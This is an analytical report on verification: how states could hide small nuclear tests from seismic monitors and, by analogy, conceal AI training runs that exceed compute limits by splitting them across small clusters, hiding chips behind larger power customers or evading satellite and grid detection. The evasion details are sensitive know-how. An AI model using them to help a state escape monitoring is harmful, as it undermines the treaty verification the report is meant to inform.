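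On 23 February Yeaw returned to the subject in Geneva, where he described a "probable explosion" and acknowledged that some countries might not fully trust American assessments, according to VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna. The State Department had told NPR that it would release more information soon. UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban* says the Washington Post reported in March that American intelligence agencies believed China had carried out a series of very small tests in recent years. The article did not make the intelligence available for outsiders to check. SWP takes the accusation seriously, but in August it judged the available evidence inconclusive. It thought that Washington could clarify matters by releasing more evidence, but might be protecting its sources. China had declined an earlier American invitation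 to send observers to the Nevada test site.

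## How official studies judged the evasion schemes

A government deciding whether to join a test ban needs to judge how large a test another state could hide, taking all the evasion schemes into account, and how much that state would gain. Three studies for the US government assessed this. Their estimates of the largest test that a state might plausibly hide fell from around 5 kt in 1988 to 1 or 2 kt in 2002, and to less than 1 kt across the northern continents in 2012. Monitoring improved over those years, but part of the drop came from a change in the question the studies addressed.

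### How low a limit monitors could police in 1988

The first study was *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology. The United States and the Soviet Union were still testing at up to 150 kt, and several congressional committees wanted to know how far a new treaty could lower that limit.

The office counted a scheme as credible only if it was technically feasible and gave the cheater a worthwhile advantage, and most schemes did not meet that standard. A cavity shaped to steer seismic waves away from a station would not help, because monitors have stations in many directions. Dry, loose ground absorbs much of an explosion's energy, but the Soviet Union had too little of it to muffle more than 1 or 2 kt, and a test there might leave a crater. Decoupling remained the main worry, especially if the state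 also set off a chemical blast to explain the remaining signal.

The office found no credible way to cheat with tests above 10 kt. For tests between about 1 and 10 kt, monitors would need stations inside the Soviet Union and treaty rules on large chemical explosions. Most experts thought that with both, monitors could police a limit of around 5 kt, though opinions ranged from 1 to 10 kt. Below 1 or 2 kt, a cheater would have more kinds of rock to choose from, and nobody had shown that monitors could reliably identify such small muffled tests. The office argued that some tests would always be too small to monitor, but it did not conclude that a complete ban was unverifiable. It said governments had to weigh the harm from those tests against the benefits of the treaty.

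The Office of Technology Assessment compared the remaining disagreement to whether a glass is half full or half empty. An analyst who made cautious assumptions about the monitors and generous ones about the cheater could conclude that a partly decoupled test of 10 or 20 kt might escape identification. An analyst who made the opposite assumptions could conclude that monitors could catch a fully decoupled test of a fraction of a kiloton.

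### The verdicts of 2002 and 2012

The second study followed the Senate's rejection of the CTBT in 1999. According to Pierce Corden, the Clinton administration asked John Shalikashvili, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to review the senators' concerns, and he asked the National Academy of Sciences for technical advice. The Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* notes that the Academy's panel included three former directors of American nuclear weapons laboratories.

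The National Academy of Sciences began with a simple upper bound. If monitors can detect a coupled explosion of 100 tons, and a cavity divides the signal by 70, a state could hide

100 tons × 70 = 7 kt

The panel called this figure implausible because the cheater would have to overcome many other obstacles at once. It concluded that a state could not reliably hide a test larger than 1 or 2 kt. It gave no calculation for this lower figure, which is an expert judgement about the whole plan rather than the measured limit of any instrument. The panel acknowledged that specialists had found it hard to agree on a maximum.

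In 2012 the National Research Council looked at the problem more explicitly from the cheater's side. It replaced the monitors' usual 90 per cent threshold with the assumption that a cheater would accept at most a 10 per cent chance of detection. The table shows how much this assumption matters.

| Stations | Chance of detection | Coupled test | Decoupled in salt (factor 70) | Decoupled in hard rock (factor 20–40) |
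|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMS, northern continents | 90% | 90 tons | 6.2 kt | 1.7–3.6 kt |
| IMS, northern continents | 10% | 35 tons | 2.5 kt | 0.7–1.4 kt |
| Regional networks | 90% | 22 tons | 1.6 kt | 0.4–0.9 kt |
| Regional networks | 10% | 6 tons | 0.4 kt | 0.1–0.2 kt |

The council warned against treating these yields as achievable, because nobody has demonstrated a factor of 70 at a kiloton or more. It concluded that a cheater in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below 1 kt to keep the risk of detection at 10 per cent. It considered evasion credible only below a few kilotons worldwide, and only up to a few hundred tons at well-monitored sites.

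If monitors must be 90 per cent confident of detecting a test, the limit for the IMS alone is still 6.2 kt in salt, close to the 5 kt that most experts favoured in 1988. The match is partly a coincidence, because the earlier experts assumed stations inside the Soviet Union and wanted to identify tests as well as detect them. But it shows that the verdict depends heavily on whether the monitor's confidence or the cheater's matters. Between 2.5 and 6.2 kt, neither the cheater nor monitors using only the IMS could be sure whether a decoupled test in salt would be detected, so people can agree on all the figures and still disagree about whether a ban is verifiable.

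The National Research Council thought that, apart from tests below the detection level, only decoupling and mine masking deserved serious discussion. It rejected two lesser-known ideas. One was to absorb the explosion's energy with carbon placed in the cavity, which had failed in very small American tests decades earlier. The other was to test in the rubble left by a previous explosion. Monitors know where the large rubble zones are, and broken rock is likely to let gas escape. However, explosions close to earlier ones at Degelen Mountain, in Kazakhstan, reportedly produced signals about ten times weaker than expected, so the council recommended further research.

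### Obstacles that a cheater must clear together

The 2002 study posed ten questions that a state planning a decoupled test would have to answer. The 2012 study expanded them into nine groups:

1. Find suitable rock that is nearly uniform over hundreds of metres, and dig there in secret.
2. In salt, obtain enough water, dispose of the brine and achieve strong decoupling at yields well above Sterling's 0.38 kt.
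3. In hard rock, hide the waste, pay for the excavation and deal with cracks and flooding.
4. Prevent the cavity from collapsing and keep the ground above from sinking enough for satellite radar to notice.
5. Contain the radioactive gas, although detectors have become much more sensitive.
6. Keep the seismic signal below what monitors can detect now and may be able to detect later.
7. Find a remote, secure site and keep everyone involved quiet, including those who use the results.
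8. Stay within the planned yield, collect useful data with few cables and drill holes, repeat the test if necessary and clean up before inspectors arrive.
9. If a mine provides the cover, find suitable rock beneath it and time the test to one of its blasts.

A state using salt without a mine as cover would face seven of these groups. Neither study attached probabilities to them, but suppose the state had a 90 per cent chance of success with each group and the outcomes were independent. Its chance of succeeding with all seven would be 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. Showing that each problem has a solution therefore does not show that the whole plan would probably work.

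However, the obstacles are not independent. A state with good miners and long testing experience would have better odds on several of them at once, so multiplying average odds would underestimate its chance of success. Overcoming some obstacles also makes others harder. A deeper cavity contains gas better but is harder to keep open, and more instruments yield better data but require more people and equipment to hide.

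### The risk over a series of tests

States have usually needed several tests to gain confidence in a new weapon. If each test carries a probability p of exposure, and the outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one exposure in n tests is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each test carries a 10 per cent risk of detection, the chance of escaping five times is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the risk of exposure is about 41 per cent. Over ten tests, the risk of exposure is 65 per cent. The National Research Council made the same calculation for shorter series and found an 81 per cent chance of evading detection in two tests and 73 per cent in three.

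The formula overstates the risk if the tests succeed or fail together. Suppose the 10 per cent is the chance that a particular cavity leaks. Monitors would then find gas after the first test or not at all, so the risk for the whole series stays at 10 per cent, however many tests the state carries out. The same applies if the main uncertainty is whether a foreign agent works at the site.

Repetition can also make each test riskier than the last. An explosion may damage the cavity wall, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that repeated events at one place would look suspicious. Analysts can also use a recording of one test as a template to search for others, including earlier ones they had missed. If the risk of detection rose by five percentage points each time, from 10 per cent for the first test to 30 per cent for the fifth, the chance of at least one detection would be 68 per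 cent, compared with 41 per cent if the risk stayed at 10 per cent.

The council's 10 per cent figure covers only seismic detection by at least three stations. Gas, satellite images and informers would add to the risk of detection. But to expose a test, monitors must also show that the event they detected was nuclear. A weak signal can leave that question open for years, as it has with the 2020 event near Lop Nur.

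### What a hidden test would be worth

Both Academy studies also considered what a state could learn from tests of different sizes. The simplest nuclear weapons rely on fission alone. A boosted weapon adds a little fusion fuel to increase the fission yield, and a thermonuclear weapon uses a fission explosion to set off a separate fusion stage. The table summarizes the council's 2012 assessment.

| Yield | Prospect of hiding the test | Possible use for a state with little test experience | Possible use for an experienced state |
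|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 ton | Good | Practice with weapons physics | Safety tests; checks of some simple designs and computer codes |
| 1–100 tons | Depends strongly on the place | Safety tests; work on unboosted designs | Development of low-yield weapons |
| 100 tons–1 kt | Poor without evasion, better with it | Improved fission designs | Full tests of compact weapons up to 1 kt |
| 1–10 kt | Unlikely | First work on boosted weapons; full tests of fission weapons up to 10 kt | Development of low-yield boosted and some thermonuclear weapons |
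| Above 10 kt | None | Eventually, boosted and thermonuclear weapons | New types of strategic weapon |

The safety tests check that a weapon would produce almost no nuclear yield if its explosive went off by accident at a single point.

The states best able to hide a test have relatively little to gain from it. Russia and China already have tested thermonuclear weapons, and the council thought they would need several multi-kiloton tests before they could deploy new types of strategic weapon outside their past experience. An inexperienced state has more to learn, but the most useful tests are too large to hide. The National Academy of Sciences added that designing a very low-yield device and learning much from testing it both take considerable skill.

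A state also doesn't need a hidden test to acquire its first bomb. The United States had never tested the type of weapon it dropped on Hiroshima, and South Africa built six weapons with a more modern version of the design without testing them. A test ban makes it harder to move from these heavy, inefficient weapons to lighter, more powerful ones.

The 2002 panel compared hidden testing under a treaty with full compliance and with having no treaty. It concluded that cheating the monitors could miss would remove very little of the benefit of a ban that everyone obeyed. Without a treaty, more states might test openly and master boosted and thermonuclear weapons, which the panel considered a far greater danger to the United States than hidden testing.

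This conclusion depends on counting only harm to the United States. The panel thought that India or Pakistan could improve its weapons much more, relative to what it already had, than Russia or China could with the same number of tests. It also thought that India might hide a decoupled test of up to about 1 kt. Pakistan might reasonably consider such a test more serious than the United States would.

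A single test can also be valuable, and it carries less risk than a series. The council noted that an experienced state might use one to confirm that it had fixed a warhead fault, and a new nuclear state might use one to check that its first device worked. It considered inexperienced states the most likely to decide that one test of several kilotons was worth the risk.

### The dispute over worst cases

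The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reports that opponents of the treaty see many opportunities for evasion and fear that secret tests could put the United States at a serious disadvantage. Larry Turnbull, the intelligence scientist whom Senator Lott quoted in 1999, argued that monitors underestimated what a capable state could build. This argument is strongest for Russia and China, which both Academy studies named as the states most likely to succeed. Both have large territories in which to choose a site and long experience of containing explosions.

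Critics also raise a valid concern about tests of less than a ton, which a steel vessel can hide from distant instruments. The Soviet Union carried out about 90 of these "hydronuclear" experiments. The United States used its own during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 to solve safety problems, but Soviet scientists also used theirs to study plutonium and uranium under extreme pressure. American experience may therefore be a poor guide to what Russia could learn from such tests.

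The council concluded that these tests could help Russia maintain or modernise its arsenal but were unlikely to give it new strategic capabilities. The 2002 panel went further and said Russia could develop a battlefield weapon with a 10-ton yield using only tests in the kilogram range. It still expected little change in the threat to the United States, because Russia already had so many weapons. Critics who worry about battlefield weapons near Russia's borders can accept the panel's technical findings but reject its conclusion about the threat.

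Lynn Sykes and the council's seismologists object that worst-case claims about larger tests extrapolate Sterling's factor of 70 too far. Some of these claims fail even if the factor applies. With its signal reduced 70-fold, a 50 kt test would still look like a coupled explosion of about 700 tons, and a 20 kt test like one of nearly 300 tons. Both are well above the 100 tons that the 2002 panel thought monitors could detect.

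The arithmetic doesn't settle the argument for tests of 1 to 10 kt. The council cites Turnbull himself for the view that decoupling is impractical above 10 kt. Its seismologists considered decoupled tests of 1 to 10 kt "not credible" for the countries that concern the United States, but the evidence for that judgment is thin too. The Soviet test at Azgir decoupled poorly in a cavity that was too small for it, so it doesn't show that a large enough cavity would also fail. The seismologists argue mainly that it would be hard to build such a cavity in secret and contain the gas. These difficulties make a successful decoupled test at these yields unlikely, but no experiment has ruled one out.

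The three studies also share some experts, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Sykes and Paul Richards sat on the advisory panel for the 1988 study, and Sykes's work underlies much of the 2012 study.

### Whether uncertainty deters a cheater

The Office of Technology Assessment observed that even a slight chance of detection might deter a state from cheating, while the other side usually wants much more certainty that it would catch a violation. A ban could therefore work with monitors who would miss some tests. How well it works depends on what the state stands to gain and lose. Suppose a state gains G if its tests stay hidden, and gains nothing and loses C if they are exposed. Cheating pays, on average, if

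(1 − P) G > P C

A long programme is much easier to deter than a single test. With a 10 per cent risk of exposure, the loss from exposure has to be more than nine times the gain to deter the state, but with the 41 per cent risk from the five-test example, it has to be only about 1.4 times the gain.

The state also has to guess P, because it doesn't know all the sensors and informers it faces. The 2002 panel argued that a state could not foresee how to hide every trace from inspectors. It also can't know whether analysts will later find its tests in old recordings, as they found the small Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk. A cautious state would therefore make its tests smaller than the physics alone requires, or not test at all.

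But not every state is cautious, and one that trusted calculations like those that failed at Azgir might expect far more muffling than it would get. Monitors would probably detect its test but would not have deterred it. The council also excluded states that, like North Korea, test to demonstrate their power and so want others to notice.

Deterrence also requires that exposure has consequences. The 2002 panel expected that, if the evidence was strong, most governments would treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a tacit admission of guilt. It also thought that winning the votes to inspect a major power could be difficult. Because the treaty is not in force, nobody can demand an inspection, so a state that leaves only ambiguous evidence may face few consequences.

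The argument is weakest for tests below about a ton in sealed vessels, where a state would worry mainly about informers and intercepted messages. For these tests, the case for a ban depends much more on their limited military value than on the chance of catching them.

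## What undeclared AI training would reveal

A nuclear test with a yield below a ton of TNT gives distant monitors almost nothing to detect. Training a powerful AI model is harder to conceal because it keeps thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Researchers who propose international limits on AI therefore focus on computing power. Inspectors can count chips, chips need buildings and electricity, and only a few companies can make them. The other main inputs, algorithms and data, are harder to track because anyone can copy them onto a drive.

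The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. An agreement can limit the FLOP of a run or the speed of a group of chips. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed two thresholds, a lower one for regulation and a higher one that no state could exceed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight later proposals, four of which set limits. The table lists them, using Nvidia's H100 chip as a unit of computing speed.

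| Proposal (2025) | Ban on training runs above | Licensing or monitoring of runs above | Licensing or monitoring of chip clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 100 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 1,000 H100s |

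The strictest proposal is MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would require a state to declare every cluster above the limit and move the chips into monitored data centres.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), monitors would then check that declared chips were doing what the state said, and that the state had no undeclared training compute, either inside a known data centre or at a hidden one. Several of the methods for these checks go back to Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Koopmanschap and Barten cite it for tracking chips from the factory, proving what a training run did and rerunning declared work to check it.

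### How large a secret training run would be

Suppose a state wants to carry out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. An H100 can deliver about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its maximum at the 16-bit precision often used for training. The state would need

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

Each chip and its share of the server draw about 1 kW in practice (Parshall 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*). If cooling and other overheads add 40 per cent, the site needs about 40 MW.

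Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest in November 2026, at about 1,037 MW excluding cooling. The servers in the example are rated at about 37 MW, also excluding cooling, or a twenty-eighth of that capacity. About 80 per cent of Epoch AI's estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so outsiders could not notice an extra 37 MW inside a declared site of that size. Monitors would need instruments or inspectors there.

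A state could also use fewer chips for longer, or train at 8-bit precision, which roughly doubles an H100's speed.

| Run | Duration | Precision | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 100 days | 16-bit | 290,000 | 400 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100 days | 16-bit | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100 days | 8-bit | 14,500 | 20 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 years | 8-bit | 2,000 | 3 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 days | 16-bit | 290 | 0.4 MW |

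Patience has a limit, because a project that starts later with better chips and methods can overtake a slow one. Parshall estimates the longest run worth starting as

T = 1 / (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At today's rates T is about four and a half months. Under an agreement like MIRI's, which would slow all three, it is about two years. An agreement that succeeded in slowing AI would therefore make long, small secret runs more worthwhile and leave monitors with a weaker signal.

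The example is also no longer at the frontier. According to Epoch AI, the first known model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and it projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A state that wanted to match the leading companies would need a larger run, which would be easier to find.

### Chip production and sales records

Chip records are probably the best place to start. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. They consider a secret factory for such chips infeasible today.

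Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips worldwide to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but that roughly a million chips might stay unaccounted for, enough for 34 simultaneous runs like the one in the example. Investigators may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15 per cent of the chips.

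Chip smuggling to China, which breaks American export controls, shows how well chip accounting works when people try to defeat it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. The central estimate, 660,000, is about 23 times what the example needs. Public allegations account for almost 300,000. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI had to make an informed guess about what share of the diverted chips had come to light. It chose 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Much of the uncertainty in the total comes from this guess.

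According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap of about 50,000 chips is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show where the chips are or prove that anyone smuggled them.

Compulsory declarations and factory inspectors should make it easier to account for chips reliably than it has been under export controls. But a state hiding its own chips could falsify customs papers and company records, which private smugglers can do only on a small scale.

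### Buildings, satellites and waste heat

Epoch AI finds data centres through company announcements, news reports and permits, then studies satellite images of them. It mainly covers sites planned for about 100 MW or more, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and says smaller ones are harder to find. A secret site would have no announcement, so monitors would depend more on satellite images.

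The most useful clue in an image is the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 MW and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, but it usually has large chillers or rows of cooling towers. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air conditioning.

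Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. They conclude that satellite detection starts to fail below roughly 10 MW, though they note that this rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The 40 MW site in the example is above that level, but the two-year version, at 3 MW, is well below it.

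Monitors who recognise a data centre must also show that it trains AI. Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that monitors using satellites are unlikely to be able to distinguish AI data centres from others and may confuse them with industrial buildings.

Infrared images could help find undeclared data centres, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. A data centre that runs and cools its chips constantly may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, while an office warms and cools. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes infrared as particularly promising for concealed sites. But telephone exchanges, cold stores and many factories also run around the clock, so a steady temperature would narrow the search without proving that a site is a data centre.

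Satellites can also photograph the construction of a data centre and its power lines. If the state built underground, it would have to excavate, as it would for a decoupling cavity. Scher and Thiergart suggest using existing methods for detecting underground construction. A state that converted an existing factory would leave fewer of these traces.

### Electricity use

Parshall asked whether the American power grid could reveal much smaller sites, including clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered. Such a cluster draws about 26 kW with cooling, as much as 20 households, and runs day and night. Most businesses close at night, so their average load is only about half their peak. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six averaged above 90 per cent of their peak in a typical month.

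Utilities can find a hidden load even when no meter looks suspicious. They measure the power entering a branch of the grid, then subtract normal losses and what all the known customers use, which leaves the unrecorded use. BC Hydro, a utility in British Columbia, used this method against cannabis growers who were stealing electricity at up to about 4,000 sites, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kW, about the same as 16 chips.

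A careful cheater would put the chips behind the meter of a much larger customer. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the chips, and finds about 235,000 American sites that could hide 16. Inspectors would then have to visit some of them. If k of N possible hosts contain chips, and inspectors visit n hosts at random, the chance that they miss every one is about

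(1 − n/N)ᵏ

A two-year run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 131 such clusters. Inspectors would have to visit about 5,300 sites over the two years, or 2,650 a year, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one cluster. The table compares this with other runs, and with Parshall's worst case, in which the cheater can also hide small clusters behind much larger hosts.

| Run | Clusters of 16 chips | Inspections a year | Inspections a year, worst case |
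|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,100 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,650 | 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

For comparison, the American workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Small runs are harder to catch because they involve fewer sites. A run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only two clusters, and by the same formula inspectors would need to make about 90,000 visits a year. Random inspections are therefore a plausible way to police a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not MIRI's limit, which is the strictest anyone has proposed.

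Few industrial sites use enough power to mask the 29,000-chip site in the example. A host with five times its power demand would use 200 MW, and Parshall estimates that only about fifty American industrial sites use 150 MW or more.

All these figures assume that monitors can trust the meters and that each inspection finds any chips at the site. Parshall was considering well-funded private cheaters. A government that controls its utilities could falsify the readings, and it could also generate power off the grid, a possibility Parshall leaves out. Foreign monitors checking a state would need their own instruments on the grid or another way to check the data.

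### Network links

In conventional training, the chips exchange results after every step, so developers normally put them in one building. The DiLoCo method lets separate clusters, each with a full copy of the model, train for many steps before they exchange updates. This reduces traffic between sites so much that it becomes a weak clue to undeclared training. Parshall's inspection figures are based on a connection of only 1 gigabit per second per site, while MIRI's draft would allow 25 gigabits per second between unregistered clusters.

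A memory limit constrains this method more. Each cluster must hold the whole model in its chips' memory, which the draft caps at 1,280 gigabytes for an unregistered cluster, so the cheater would have to train a smaller model for longer to reach the same performance. According to Parshall, this raises the number of 16-chip sites needed from 131 to 298 for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and from 1,313 to almost 34,000 for 10²⁷. A state could avoid the cap by soldering extra memory onto its chips, but it would need technicians to do this.

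### Staff, whistleblowers and intelligence

Servers break down, and Parshall estimates that every 16 chips need a technician's attention about once a year. The 29,000 chips in the example would therefore need about five repairs a day. The project would also employ AI researchers, electricians and network engineers, and any of these workers might reveal it.

How much this helps depends on how likely each person is to come forward. Suppose 200 people know about the project and each decides independently whether to report it. If each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. If harsh punishment reduces each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls to 18 per cent. Baker and colleagues also consider whistleblower programmes simple to set up but uncertain to work, because their effect depends on how many accomplices there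 are and how loyal they are.

Monitors could also start by looking for the people involved. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that intelligence agencies identify individuals and organisations likely to do forbidden research, then investigate them through interviews, informers and financial records of hiring or chip rentals. It also proposes anonymous channels for whistleblowers. There are few enough leading AI researchers that several leaving public work at once might attract attention.

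IFP, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power without the other side's cooperation. This could reveal a hidden site that no inspector would be allowed to visit. But Baker and colleagues note that third parties find such intelligence hard to check, which also hampered the American accusation about Lop Nur.

### What the estimates assume about the cheater

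Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold of 10,000 chips applies to a site that nobody is hiding. If a state tries to conceal a site, they think monitors could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the example. They don't estimate the probability of finding such a site. They list two of the four proposals that set limits, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and *Keep the Future Human*, as having no measures for detecting hidden facilities.

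Baker and colleagues assume that states are determined to conceal violations, but they consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself. Three rely on devices in or attached to the chips, and three on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. For now, they expect that a state could get round the technical layers, so verification would depend on the human ones, whose effectiveness they call unclear. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also rests on pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics, according to IAPS, a research institute whose staff contributed to it.

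The most optimistic estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its plan for an agreement between the United States and China, each side expects the other to cheat as much as it can. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the group still thinks the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mainly through sales records and the size of the largest data centres. Nobody has tried a search on that scale. Even if the estimate is right, the remaining 1.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million chips is about 300,000, ten times as many as the example needs.

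The group accepts that shortfall because it calculates that a secret project with such a small share of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The acceptable number of hidden chips therefore depends on how much a state can do with them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to keep reducing the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities, so a number that is tolerable when an agreement begins may later be too high.

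## Test-ban evasion schemes applied to hidden AI training

Comparisons between AI agreements and nuclear arms control usually start with materials. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likens AI chips to fissile material because each is a scarce resource that accounts for most of the technology's risk. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that if chips kept tamper-evident records of their activity, checking them would mostly involve difficulties that arms control has already overcome. But a state that hides chips from inspectors poses a problem closer to that of a secret nuclear test. The comparisons below between test-ban evasion schemes and ways of hiding AI training are this report's inferences from the history of each field, except where a published author is named.

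### Splitting a run over many small sites

A cavity weakens an explosion's whole signal, but splitting a training run reduces only the power demand at each site, from about 3 MW to 26 kW in the previous section's two-year example. The total power demand stays at least as high, and every extra site is another place where someone could find chips. A monitor needs to know how much efficiency a split run loses, because the cheater has to make up any loss with more chips and sites.

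Sites that use the DiLoCo method exchange only the changes in their copies of the model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, gives the average change as

Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ)

where M is the number of sites, θ is the shared model at the last exchange and θₘ is site m's copy now. The sites use Δ to update the shared model and carry on. Between exchanges the copies drift apart, so the average of many copies improves the model less than the same amount of computing would at one site.

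Splitting training across a few sites can cause very little loss in performance. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Models trained this way averaged 64.1 per cent on benchmarks, against 64.4 per cent with conventional training.

Smaller sites with ordinary internet connections can also train a useful model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained together. Each site needed at least eight B200 chips, roughly equal to 18 H100s, so the smallest were only slightly above the 16-H100 limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) draft agreement. The sites exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold, which together cut the traffic more than 4,000-fold. The model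 scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 per cent for Llama 2 70B, an older model that Meta trained centrally on nearly twice as much text, but it did slightly worse on several other tests. Training took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, half of what MIRI's draft would allow.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes a run called INTELLECT-2 that coordinated more than 800 computers or clusters. But the run refined an existing model, which is easier to split up than training one from scratch. The estimates below for training from scratch across hundreds or thousands of sites are extrapolations. Epoch AI notes that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the computing power by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much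 computing power as one site to reach the same performance.

Rahman (2026) built a more detailed simulator for *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* It multiplies separate penalties for infrequent exchanges, compression, averaging many copies and, where necessary, splitting a copy between sites. The table shows the cheapest plans it found for a two-year run over links of 100 megabits per second, with each cluster no faster than 16 H100s. The fourth column compares each plan's cost with the cost of the same run at one site, calculated from Rahman's chip prices and speeds.

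| Size of run (FLOP) | Clusters | Hardware cost | Cost relative to one site | Well-planned central run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 times | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 3 times | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | $441 million | 12 times | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 38 times | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

In the first row, two clusters slightly exceed the target. Rahman concludes that splitting a run makes it about three times as expensive, but this holds only for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10²⁶, the simulator's cheapest plan divides each copy of the model between two clusters, which must exchange intermediate results over a slow link. Rahman's figures imply that the chips would run at less than a tenth of their normal speed.

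A hidden run is easier to find if it needs more clusters. Parshall's estimate of 131 clusters for a 10²⁶ run assumed links ten times as fast and allowed almost nothing for lost efficiency. With 131 clusters spread over 235,000 possible American hosts, inspectors would need 5,300 random visits over two years for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. With 4,706 clusters, they would need only about 150, or 75 a year. According to Rahman, the United States and Russia carried out 18 short-notice inspections a year at each other's nuclear sites from 2011 to 2022.

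However, the cheater could pay for faster links. In Rahman's simulator, a 10²⁵ run needs 34 clusters at 100 megabits per second but only 16 at 1 gigabit, close to Parshall's 13. The penalties are also uncertain. Rahman derived the main ones from experiments with at most 16 copies of models with at most 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated them to up to 250 times as many copies. By comparison, analysts who apply Sterling's decoupling factor to a 10 kt test extrapolate 26-fold in yield. The error could favour either side. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites findings that distributed training methods work better as models grow, which would make large split runs more efficient than small experiments suggest.

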